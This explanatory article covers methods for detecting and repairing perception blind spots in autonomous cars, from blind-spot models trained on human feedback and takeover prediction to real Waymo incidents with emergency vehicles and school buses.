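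### Telling a blind spot from a slip

The 2019 method gives the same label to a human who never notices trucks and to one who was careless for a moment. This shared label may be enough for choosing who drives next, but not for deciding whether the human needs a warning light or more practice.

In 2021, Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the Generative Error Model, the method mentioned earlier that distinguishes missing features from random mistakes. It applies to either a program or a person, which they call the actor. An observer who knows the real state and the best action in it watches the actor and tries to explain the errors.

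The model describes how an error could come about, step by step. Some features of the real state are hidden from the actor, which leaves an incomplete observation. The actor fills the gaps with an assumption, such as taking every big white vehicle for a van. They then choose the best action for the situation they believe they are in, except that with probability η they act at random. The observer works backwards from the actions to find which hidden features, b, and which noise level, η, explain them best:

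P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) Πᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π(aᵢ | s, η)

D is the record of the actor's behaviour. For each recorded action aᵢ, the observer removes the hidden features from the real state to get the observation oᵢ, then considers every situation s that the actor might have assumed. The last term is the probability of the action if the actor believed s and had noise level η. The product over all actions (Π) measures how well a given b and η explain the whole record, and P(b) and P(η) are how plausible they were beforehand.

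A consistent pattern of errors distinguishes a blind spot from random mistakes. Suppose a driver passes five ambulances without yielding and handles 15 vans correctly. If the driver can't recognise ambulances and otherwise chooses wrongly 5% of the time, this record has a probability of about 0.36. If the driver recognises ambulances but chooses wrongly 25% of the time, the probability is about 0.000013. The record is about 27,000 times more likely under the first explanation, even though either could produce five failures in 20 encounters.

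In the grid test with red and green objects, the model also estimated what the colour-blind program assumed about an object's colour. The program's moves fitted a belief that an object had about an 80% chance of being green. The model can't determine whether the program weighed up both colours each time or assumed green in eight cases out of ten.

In the kitchen test, participants had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 orders from memory, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The 14 ingredients included salt and sugar, which looked identical. About 24% of the recorded actions were errors. Confusing salt with sugar accounted for roughly seven percentage points, and forgetting and carelessness for the other 17, so more than twice as many unrelated mistakes obscured the blind spot.

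The researchers assumed that each participant had at most three unrecognisable ingredients, which leaves 470 possible combinations. The model identified the right one, salt and sugar, about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. A version that assumed a noise level of only 1% did very badly, because it again counted slips as further blind spots. The full model did almost as well as a version given roughly the right noise level. It also correctly inferred that participants most often thought the salt was sugar.

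A 30% success rate is far above chance, but most participants would still get a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. The model also treats each feature as always visible or always hidden, whereas a driver may see a motorcyclist well by day and badly at night. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest allowing partial visibility and blind spots that depend on the situation.

An observer who already knows the right action is harder to find on a road. In the 2019 example, the car could perhaps take that role near trucks, where its own policy is good. If the human drove among simulated trucks for an hour, the car could compare the human's actions with its own instead of guessing how the human behaves there. Neither paper tests this combination.

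### If the car can't perceive what the human uses

The 2019 method assumes that features the car also perceives can explain the human's actions. A car that can't perceive ambulances would do worse than miss the blind spot.

When the human pulls over for an ambulance and the car would have driven on, the car finds no missing feature to explain the difference. The labelling rule then treats the mismatch as a human error and marks the situation as safe for the car and a blind spot for the human, so the car becomes more likely to keep control next time. The 2018 method would at least have counted the same mismatch as an objection to the car's driving. An engineer would therefore need to know which of the two causes applies before choosing a method, and the car's behaviour doesn't reveal that.

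The rule also checks whether a feature is present, meaning its value is 1. This works for an input such as "ambulance two lengths behind". Loudness or brightness would first need a cut-off, and a siren too faint to reach the cut-off would again count against the human.

### When both drivers are wrong

The equations for the shares have no category for situations that both drivers get wrong, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that they don't handle such situations. Worse, if neither the car nor the human would yield to an unmarked police car, their actions match, so the method labels the situation safe for both.

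A human can give a driverless car the wrong answer just when it needs help, as happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A driverless taxi run by Waymo had stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB, the taxi sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

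Waymo's cars were already known to have trouble with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In this case, the car had stopped correctly and was uncertain enough to ask, so this wasn't the usual kind of blind spot, where the car gives no sign of uncertainty. But the human's mistake also involved a school bus, and the 2019 method assumes that the human's mistakes won't overlap with the car's weaknesses.

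A remote assistant's mistakes may well overlap with the car's more than a driver's do. A driver can look out of the window, whereas a remote assistant depends on what the car sends. If glare hides a flashing light from the car's cameras, it probably hides it from the assistant too.

All seven US companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, said their systems would ignore dangerous guidance, but the report cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. This protection works when the car can recognise the danger by itself, such as a pedestrian in its path. In a blind spot it can't, so it has no grounds for rejecting a wrong answer.

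### How long a hand-off takes

In the 2019 tests, as in the earlier ones, control passed without delay, but a human driver needs time to look up, understand the traffic and act. Since a car with a blind-spot model asks for help, research on takeover requests gives an idea of how much time the driver needs.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time from request to first deliberate input was 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers may respond faster in real cars than in simulators, since four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that averaged 1.14 seconds. Averages understate the problem because a minority of drivers take much longer.

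The driver's first input is also only the start of a safe takeover. The studies in the review recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds. From these recommendations, the reviewers calculated an average of 2.65 seconds for taking over plus a 6-second margin. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

The blind-spot model would therefore have to warn the human almost nine seconds before they need to act. At that point, an ambulance approaching 10 metres per second faster than the car would still be about 87 metres behind. But the hand-off rule scores only the current observation, and the labels describe situations where the drivers already disagree. To give enough notice, the researchers would have to copy those labels back to earlier observations, most of which would be harmless. The car would then ask the human to take over more often, and according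 to the review, drivers can mistake very early requests for false alarms.

Some cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles and found that in scenarios where the car left its lane, the takeover request came only about half a second beforehand, around a fifth of the average takeover time. Those requests relied on the cars' own detection of their limits. A blind-spot model might give more notice, but only if it was trained to look ahead.

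Even drivers who choose to take over, and so have presumably seen the problem, don't end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and they estimate that about a quarter lasted longer than five. These figures don't show that drivers made the situation more dangerous, because it was often still getting worse when they took over. But they do suggest that a hand-off at the last safe moment for the car is probably too late for the human.

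A driverless taxi has no driver to take over. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the company's remote staff answer specific questions from the car but don't watch it continuously or drive it. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A person needs much longer than that to understand a scene, so the car has to be able to wait safely for an answer. It can do that behind a stopped school bus, but usually not in the middle lane with an ambulance approaching.

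Staffing also limits how often a fleet's cars can get help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help. If each taxi needed an assistant 14% of the time, as the useful model that relied on a human least did in Flappy Bird, about 420 taxis would need one at any given moment. That is six times as many as 70 assistants could handle if each helped one taxi at a time.

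## How are blind spots found and repaired in cars that use cameras and neural networks?

Dawid-Skene relies on the same observation recurring, as it did in the games, but camera images almost never repeat. An image reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, still contains 150,528 numbers, and a passing cloud changes thousands of them. If a car stored each label under the exact camera image, nearly every image would have only one label.

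The algorithm can't work with only one label per image, however many images there are. Suppose objections are reliable, so that q is zero. An image then draws an objection with probability α × p, where α is the share of images that are blind spots and p is the share of labels in a blind spot that are objections. The labels are enough to estimate this product, but not α and p separately. If 0.2% of images draw an objection, 10% of images could be blind spots with a 2% objection rate, or 2% could be blind spots with a 10% rate.

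Ramakrishnan and colleagues anticipated the problem in their 2020 article and outlined a solution but did not test it. The car would group similar states, or learn a compact set of features that describe what matters for the task regardless of how the scene looks. All verdicts within a group would then count as labels for one observation, and Dawid-Skene could combine them as before. A deep neural network could replace the random forest. Compact features would also make it easier to estimate which situations tend to follow which, so the car could still copy objections to the situations that follow.

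Group size matters a lot. Suppose one image in a thousand draws an objection, at random. About 1% of groups of ten images would contain an objection, compared with 63% of groups of 1,000. If one reliable objection is enough to establish a blind spot, a car using groups of 1,000 would ask for help in most situations. But very small groups have too few labels to combine.

The choice of features also matters because it determines which images are grouped together. A method that removes differences in appearance might also remove flashing lights. If the features come from the driving network itself, and it trained without ambulances, it may represent an ambulance in nearly the same way as a van, even though the images differ.

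Perceptual aliasing in a camera-based car probably occurs most often when the network discards a difference that the camera recorded. The pixels of an ambulance and a van are hardly ever identical, so the data often contains enough to tell them apart. This makes the mistake easier to repair than in a car without a suitable sensor, but somebody still has to find it.

### Learning from takeovers on test drives

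Test drives of automated cars produce labels as a by-product, because a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) collected 2,549 such disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends, from six months of test drives by BMW development cars on city streets and highways near Munich. The ten seconds before each disengagement served as an example of failure, and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving served as examples of success.

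Kuhn skipped the grouping step and used a neural network to determine which images belong together. To show the network how a scene was changing, he took four frames, one second apart, and subtracted each from the next. In the resulting images, the unchanging road mostly cancels out, while a car cutting in from the right stands out. From these images, the network calculates a probability of failure ten times a second.

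The test set had 510 new sequences, half of which ended in a disengagement. The network that used images predicted the outcome correctly 83.6% of the time, and one that used only the car's speed, steering and acceleration did so 78.2% of the time. Combining both kinds of data with the car's planned path raised the accuracy to 89.1%. The combined version still predicted over 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in less than 15% of the uneventful cases. Seven seconds is close to the 8.65 seconds that research suggests a driver needs to take over.

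Kuhn also tried to predict failures from uncertainty. He trained five copies of a steering network and treated a large spread in their outputs as a warning. This method was right only 63.1% of the time overall, and it was no better than guessing when predicting failures seven seconds ahead. The result fits the argument that uncertainty is a poor guide to blind spots, although Kuhn measured the uncertainty of a stand-in network, not of BMW's own software.

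Another method compares the car's steering with that of a separate network and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. Kuhn reports that Fridman and colleagues used it to predict a Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. On the BMW data it was right 56.6% of the time. The Tesla recordings came from highways, while the BMW recordings included city streets, so high accuracy on one car and one type of road may not carry over to another.

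The high scores also depend on a test in which half the sequences ended in failure. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second stretches, so a system that wrongly flagged 15% of them would give about 54 false warnings. If one stretch in a hundred ended in a disengagement, only about one warning in 18 would be correct.

The predictor may have learned partly to recognise busy junctions, since the BMW cars drove more slowly before disengagements than during uneventful driving. The version without images relied heavily on this difference in speed. It tended to miss failures at high speed and to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble. A warning at every busy junction could still be useful to a driver, but it wouldn't help engineers find a danger they hadn't thought of.

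Some disengagements in the data don't reveal a blind spot either, because the car's own safety system detected a problem, such as too small a distance to another vehicle, and switched the automation off. Only the safety driver's takeovers show mistakes the car would have gone on making. Kuhn's figures combine both kinds of disengagement, so they don't show how well the network predicts the mistakes that the car missed.

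The method also cannot predict a danger that no test car has encountered. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, where Kuhn did this work, states that the system only recognises situations like those it has seen before. The developers partly make up for this by storing the data centrally, so that each car can learn from takeovers across the whole fleet.

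Before Kuhn's thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) described training a second network on a driving network's failures. The second network learns to predict where the driving network's speed or steering will be off by more than a set amount, and a human drives in those scenes. The researchers compared this with alerting the human at regular intervals, for shares of human driving from 1% to 100% of the time, and report that it improved safety. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made no such comparison in their game tests.

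### Predicting a takeover or noticing one

More recent evidence suggests that takeovers are much harder to predict than Kuhn's figures imply. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered recordings from 173 drivers of real cars with assistance systems like those that Wang and Zhou studied. Their benchmark uses 162 hours of these recordings, with 1,793 takeovers. A model must predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds.

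The researchers score the models by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and roughly measures the share of warnings that are right, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of moments that come just before a takeover. With data from the pedals and steering wheel, one model scored 0.478, against 0.120 for guessing. When the researchers hid the driver's inputs and used only data from at least one second before the driver began to act, the same type of model scored 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing. Most of the first model's success had come from detecting that the driver was already braking or steering.

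Wang and colleagues then tried up to 60 seconds of data, video of the road, the driver's posture and more elaborate networks, but none of these raised the score above 0.070. When they allowed one false alarm per hour, the models predicted at most 2% of the takeovers. They conclude that the recordings contain little advance information about takeovers, so a larger network wouldn't help.

The study also partly tests the compact features that Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed. Features from a video network raised the score for predicting when drivers would switch the assistance on from 0.236 to 0.335, but made hardly any difference to predicting takeovers in advance. A compact description of the scene can evidently preserve useful information, but it can't add what the cameras didn't record. These cameras faced the road ahead and the cabin, so an ambulance approaching from behind would barely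 appear in the data.

Many takeovers have nothing to do with a car's mistakes, so the result doesn't show that those mistakes are unpredictable. Wang and Zhou kept only 38% of their own takeovers for analysis. A predictor can't learn much about the car's weaknesses if most of its examples show drivers leaving the motorway. Kuhn's safety drivers, by contrast, were there to catch a prototype's failures. To find out how far the two results conflict, somebody would have to test a predictor on a realistic mix of ordinary driving and takeovers that corrected a mistake, with all other takeovers left out.

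Software may be able to do some of this sorting. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method that searches the time before a disengagement for an object whose behaviour was extremely unlikely (the threshold is 0.01%). In one case, it traced the disengagement to the moment a pedestrian started to speed up. In another, it ruled out most of the parked and moving objects and picked the vehicle that had cut in. The method could also help when drivers correct the car late, because it identifies when the problem began rather than when the driver reacted.

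The method correctly recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames (92.5%) from casual disengagements, where nothing in the traffic had prompted the driver to step in. The figure rose to 99.7% when the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres could be responsible. With that assumption, the method could dismiss a justified takeover for an ambulance as casual, since a good driver may pull over when the siren is still 100 metres away.

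### Searching recordings for confident mistakes

Takeovers reveal only the mistakes that somebody was there to correct. Engineers can also search images that a car has already recorded, where a mistake endangers nobody, but it is hard to choose which images to check. If 100 out of 100,000 vehicle images show ambulances, a random check of 500 would find at least one ambulance only about 40% of the time.

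An earlier paper, *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2016), addressed this problem for classifiers in general. It presents a method for finding inputs that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. The method needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, and a person who can check a limited number of answers.

The method first sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. Each group gets a short description in terms of those features, which in a car might be "white, tall, lights on the roof". The method then has to decide which group to check next. Checking only the group with the most errors so far could miss a worse one, while checking all groups equally would waste effort. It picks the group with the highest value of

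ū + √(2 ln N / n)

ū is the average benefit of the checks in that group so far, n is the number of those checks, and N is the number of checks across all groups. A check that finds an error earns 1 point, minus a penalty for the person's time. The second term is a bonus for groups the person has hardly checked.

Suppose the person has made 20 checks. Eight were in one group, where four found errors, and two were in a second group, where neither found any. Ignoring the penalty for time, the first group has a value of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 and the second has 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the person checks the second group next. If four more checks there also find no errors, its value falls to 1.03 and the first group's rises to 1.39, so the search returns to the first group.

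A group also has fewer errors left as the person finds them, so old results become less reliable. The method weights each result by the number of images left in the group now, divided by the number left when the person made the check. If 40 images were left then and 10 are left now, the result counts a quarter as much as a new one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on reviews and other short texts, and on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained the classifier only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black, so it could learn that anything not black is a cat. They then let the search check 20% of the images that the classifier had confidently labelled "cat". It checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often, and a group of white cats much less often. The search came closer to the result of always choosing the best group than did picking images at random, by low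 confidence or by how little they resembled the training photographs.

The grouping was part of the reason. The errors were less scattered across these groups than across random groups of the same sizes, by 32% to 37% on one measure. The researchers had removed a whole colour of dog from the training data, so it is unclear whether a driving network's errors would cluster as neatly. The photographs also didn't come from a car or a robot.

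For a driverless car, engineers could search the images confidently labelled "ordinary vehicle". If the grouping put 60 of the 100 ambulances into a group of 600 images, checking 50 images from that group would find five ambulances on average. The original method described photographs by small patches of similar pixels, but engineers could now use features from a video network, such as those Wang and colleagues publish with their recordings.

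The search works only if the available features distinguish the errors from the correct answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that without such features, no method can do better than blind search. The search also finds classification errors that may not affect driving. A car that mistakes a lorry for a van may still keep a safe distance, so engineers would have to check whether each error changes what the car does.

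### Detecting a failure while driving

A car also needs to detect, while driving, when its perception is unreliable. *Introspective Perception* (2016) describes an early system that did this on a drone. A second model learns from the drone's past errors in judging which flight paths are free of obstacles. During flight, it gives each camera image a probability of failure, and a high probability triggers an emergency manoeuvre. The manoeuvre should also change the view, because the next image from the same position might be just as misleading. The researchers designed these manoeuvres by hand for a few known types of failure. A car in the middle lane has fewer safe ways to change its view than a drone does.

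Other detectors look for unfamiliar images. Kuhn describes an experiment in which Richter and Roy trained a network to compress and reconstruct images from the corridors where a small robot car had learned to drive. When the network reconstructed an image badly, the car treated its surroundings as new and slowed down. It identified every new corridor as unfamiliar, and after further training it could drive faster there too. But some of the new buildings looked very different, even in the colour of the floor. Kuhn points out that the surroundings on a road tend to look alike, and the new element may be a single object that appears briefly.

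Such a detector could in principle use a camera to notice an ambulance, but like other novelty detection it would also react to harmless changes. Another network that Kuhn describes recognised as unfamiliar 97% of images taken at times of day missing from its training. A car with that network might ask for help every evening, even if it could drive in the dark.

A detector can also monitor the car from outside. Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues built one for intersections (*Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, 2023) and tested it with small autonomous vehicles in a miniature city. It tracks each vehicle's position and direction as it approaches, and warns crossing traffic of speeding, failing controls or perception errors. Its accuracy on the physical vehicles was over 84%.

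An outside detector doesn't depend on the car's own description of the scene, so it can detect problems that the car can't. But it still needs the right information. A car that fails to respond to an ambulance usually moves like any other car, so the detector can identify the error only if it has information about the ambulance.

Some systems try to correct errors immediately. Kuhn trained a network to predict which parts of an image another network had labelled wrongly, then used a second stage to reclassify them. On a set of driving images, the second stage correctly identified 63% of the road users in the regions the original network had mislabelled. In a separate test, he estimated each sensor's current reliability and gave less weight to the doubtful ones, which improved object detection by 4.6%. Both techniques work only if the missing information is present in the image or in another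 sensor's data.

### Finding out where the difference disappears

Once engineers have found a blind spot, they need to know why the car treats the ambulance like a van. They could record both vehicles and train two classifiers to tell them apart, one on the raw sensor data and one on the features that reach the policy. If only the first succeeds, the difference is lost somewhere between the sensors and the policy.

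| Where the difference disappears | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sensors | The siren, in a car without a microphone | Add a sensor, or ask a human |
| Between the sensors and the policy | The camera records flashing lights, but the policy receives only size, colour, position and speed | Pass the missing feature to the policy, then retrain it |
| Within the policy | The policy receives the flashing lights but trained without ambulances | Retrain on interventions or on new simulated scenes |

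A failure to separate them is weaker evidence than a success, because a better classifier or more examples might still find a difference.

### Adding the missing feature

Suppose the policy receives only "big white car", and engineers add a detector for flashing lights. The detector splits that observation into two, "big white car with lights" and "big white car without lights", so the policy can choose a different action for each.

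Even an imperfect detector helps. In the earlier example, with one ambulance per thousand big white vehicles and penalties of 100 points for failing to yield and 1 point for pulling over needlessly, a car that always drives on loses an average of 0.1 points per encounter. Suppose the detector finds the lights on 95% of ambulances but wrongly detects lights on 1% of vans, and the car pulls over at every detection. In 1,000 encounters, the car loses about 10 points at vans and an average of 5 points at missed ambulances, or 0.015 per encounter. "Big white car without lights" is still a blind spot by definition, but the car loses much less from it.

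Adding a feature is harder when nobody knows which one is missing. One approach is to save the full sensor data with every verdict and look for details that appear with the objections but not with the approvals. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 such details, each of which appears independently in 1% of scenes. With 100 approvals and one objection, about four details would fit this pattern by coincidence. A second objection from a different place would reduce the expected number to 0.04. A second objection from the same street would help much less, because both scenes would contain the same trees and shop signs.

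Ramakrishnan and colleagues' 2019 method automates this kind of search among inputs that the car detects but doesn't use. It adds the features it finds to the blind-spot models and leaves the driving policy unchanged.

A person could also say what was wrong, but a car without a feature for ambulances can't interpret "there was an ambulance." Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest a shared language built from objects, or from formal logic that describes what should happen over time. Even if the car couldn't use the driver's explanation directly, engineers could then use it to decide what to look for in the recordings.

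Recent theoretical work deals with a related problem but doesn't solve this one. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a learner that starts with a limited set of known states and adds each new state it reaches:

known states after the trip = known states before the trip ∪ states visited on the trip

The learner notices when it enters a state that isn't on its list of known states. A car that perceives an ambulance as a big white car won't notice anything new, because "big white car" is already on the list. It needs a new feature before it can recognise the ambulance as a new state. The theory also assumes that, with high probability, unknown states have no higher value than the average known state, so that the learner has somewhere safe to explore from.

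### Retraining on interventions

If the policy receives the necessary information, retraining can remove the blind spot itself. Retraining worked in the simulator tests by Cai and colleagues, who didn't deliberately hide anything from the cars. But when the car can't tell an ambulance from a van, retraining only moves the mistakes from one type of vehicle to the other.

A robot can learn which of its own actions lead to an intervention, instead of copying the human's action. *LaND* (2020) describes a model that takes a robot's current camera image and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step. A robot could use these predictions to compare several plans and choose the one least likely to make a human step in. The blind-spot model, by contrast, judges only the action that the policy would take.

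Because disengagements are rare, the researchers used training batches in which half the sequences ended in one. As with the random forest, this rebalancing makes the predicted probabilities too high, but that does no harm when a robot only compares plans. The researchers also assumed that after a human steps in, the robot stays in the same failed state whatever it does next. Like copying an objection forward, this gives the model examples of long plans without letting the robot continue into danger.

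Retraining also makes some of the old feedback obsolete. An approval from a correction session applies only to the old policy's action, not to a different action that the new policy takes in the same place. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they record what the human did, which engineers can compare with any new policy's actions. After a major update, engineers could rebuild the list of mismatches overnight, but somebody would have to supervise the car again to find out which of its new actions are unacceptable.

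## Do driverless cars still misjudge emergency vehicles, and how do their makers find out?

Driverless cars still get in the way of ambulances and fire engines, although published accounts rarely show that a car mistook one for an ordinary vehicle. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to "recognize and respond to" signs such as flashing lights, flares and smoke. The agency doesn't accept that these scenes are rare "edge cases". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets the letter as aimed at Waymo, which ran driverless cars in 11 US cities at the time.

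"Recognize and respond" covers two faults. A car may mistake an ambulance for a van, in which case it needs better information or better training to tell them apart, or it may recognise the ambulance and then do the wrong thing, in which case it needs a different rule for choosing its action. A bystander can't tell which fault occurred, and the letter doesn't give the causes of the incidents it describes.

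### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

In a widely seen case on 1 March 2026, an ambulance was heading for a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Volný's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* reports that an empty Waymo taxi blocked the street and the ambulance had to take another route. Firefighters reported that up to five more Waymo cars got in the way nearby within about 20 minutes. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the taxi inching forward without clearing the road until a police officer got in and drove it away. The head of the ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient.

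Waymo told CBS that the taxi had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. If so, it probably recognised that it needed to move but chose a manoeuvre that kept it across the road for too long. A car that had mistaken the ambulance for a delivery van would have had no obvious reason to turn round. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't explain the other five cars.

There was a longer delay in San Francisco in December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out the traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo's cars were programmed to stop at dead traffic lights and take turns with other vehicles. Many froze instead, as they do when a situation is unclear. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the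 substation lost several minutes freeing another car.

In the blackout, Waymo's cars did, in effect, detect that they needed help, but they sent so many requests at once that the assistants couldn't keep up. The cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. If each stop had needed five minutes of an assistant's time, Waymo's 70 or so on-duty assistants could have handled all 1,600 in about two hours, provided the requests had arrived evenly, but a power cut makes them arrive together. A blind-spot model would overload the assistants in the same way if a flood or a parade put hundreds of cars into flagged situations at the same time.

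Other cases are harder to classify. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that blocked a fire engine with flashing lights as it tried to turn into a hotel driveway on 14 September 2026. A hotel guest's video shows the standoff, but it is unclear from the account whether the car had identified the fire engine. In November 2026, California police slowed and held freeway traffic to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car that edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated until officers closed the gap. The car may have failed to understand what the police cars meant, or it may have recognised them and wrongly treated the gap as a way through.

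A collision with an emergency vehicle doesn't prove that the driverless car made a mistake either. When a Waymo taxi and a police car collided in Miami in the same month, Waymo said that its taxi had been stopped at a traffic light and that a third vehicle had pushed the police car into it. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that the police were still investigating. It also reports that California had just banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a series of incidents, and that the company was suspending freeway driving everywhere.

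Emergency crews signal with their hands as well as their lights. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, an Austin police lieutenant says that the cars often freeze, and often fail to recognise or respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told them. Again, a car might not detect the gesture, or it might detect it but have no suitable action to take.

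Emergency crews have done much of the adjusting so far. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed guides to help them recognise and deal with automated vehicles, and according to AI Directory, Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. That training may shorten a delay once a car is in the way, but it doesn't make the car better at recognising an ambulance.

### When flashing lights confuse the camera

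Cars with driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise, have crashed into emergency vehicles. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) cite 16 documented incidents in which Teslas with Autopilot switched on hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. They investigated whether emergency vehicles' lights could make the vehicles harder for a camera system to detect.

An object detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the software usually ignores objects that score below a threshold. Strong lights cause flare in the camera image, so a vehicle's score can rise and fall as its lights flash. A parked police car could then disappear from the driverless car's observation and reappear a moment later. Government Technology's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems?* reports that researchers tested systems built into dashboard cameras bought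 online. The systems' ability to distinguish objects fluctuated in time with the flashes, especially in the dark.

On their project page, Feldman, Shams and colleagues write that the effect appeared in various commercial driver-assistance systems and in popular open-source detectors. Its strength depends on the pattern of the flashes and on the camera's shutter speed and light sensitivity. Two cars with the same detection software but different camera settings could therefore perform differently at the same scene.

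This fault differs from perceptual aliasing because the falling score is a sign of trouble. A monitor that looked for unstable scores might catch it, but that wouldn't settle how the car should react. If the car brakes for every doubtful detection, it will sometimes brake for nothing, but if it ignores them, it may fail to brake for a real vehicle, as Wancore points out in a repost of WIRED's coverage.

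The finding also complicates giving the policy a detector for flashing lights, which seems an obvious fix for the ambulance problem, because the lights that distinguish an ambulance from a van can also degrade the image the detector relies on. The researchers' remedy is a detector trained specifically on vehicles with flashing emergency lights, which they say improves accuracy. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who took no part in the work, told WIRED that it appeared "sound".

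None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed, because the tests used dashboard cameras, and a vehicle parked in a traffic lane is dangerous even without flashing lights, particularly if the supervising driver isn't looking. But in WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a spokesperson for the regulator, NHTSA, says the agency knows of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing ahead. Cars with lidar should be less vulnerable, but the tests can't show by how much.

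### How an update sent cars past school buses

The most fully documented case involves stopped school buses, whose signals, like an ambulance's, change what nearby drivers must do. In Texas, drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses in a recall report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive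 on past the flashing red lights or the extended stop arm to clear the path.

These cars had recognised the school bus well enough to yield to it, but they chose the wrong action because they wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do. Under the 2018 definition, the situation was still a blind spot because the car's action was unacceptable. Waymo fixed the problem without adding a sensor, by making the car prioritise staying put for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way.

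The rule about priority vehicles was in the software before August and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour. It became dangerous when a different component changed. If an overseer had approved the car's behaviour at school buses in July, those approvals would have been no guide to how it behaved a few weeks later.

### Who noticed

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event that the company later linked to the fault. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped on a side street beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it and down its other side, passing close to children getting off. The two descriptions may be of the same event, but they don't quite match.

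NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the incident in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. This inference is similar to the one made in the blind-spot method after a single reliable objection.

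The news from Atlanta also led the Austin school district to check recordings from its buses, whose cameras film vehicles passing the extended stop arm. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 violations by Waymo cars since the first week of classes in August. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said none of the bus drivers had reported one.

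The bus drivers were at the scene of every violation, but their silence didn't mean they approved. They had children to load, and may not have noticed that the passing car was empty or known that anyone wanted a report. The 2018 method treats a lack of correction as approval, and a system that treated the drivers' silence the same way would have recorded each of these violations as approved.

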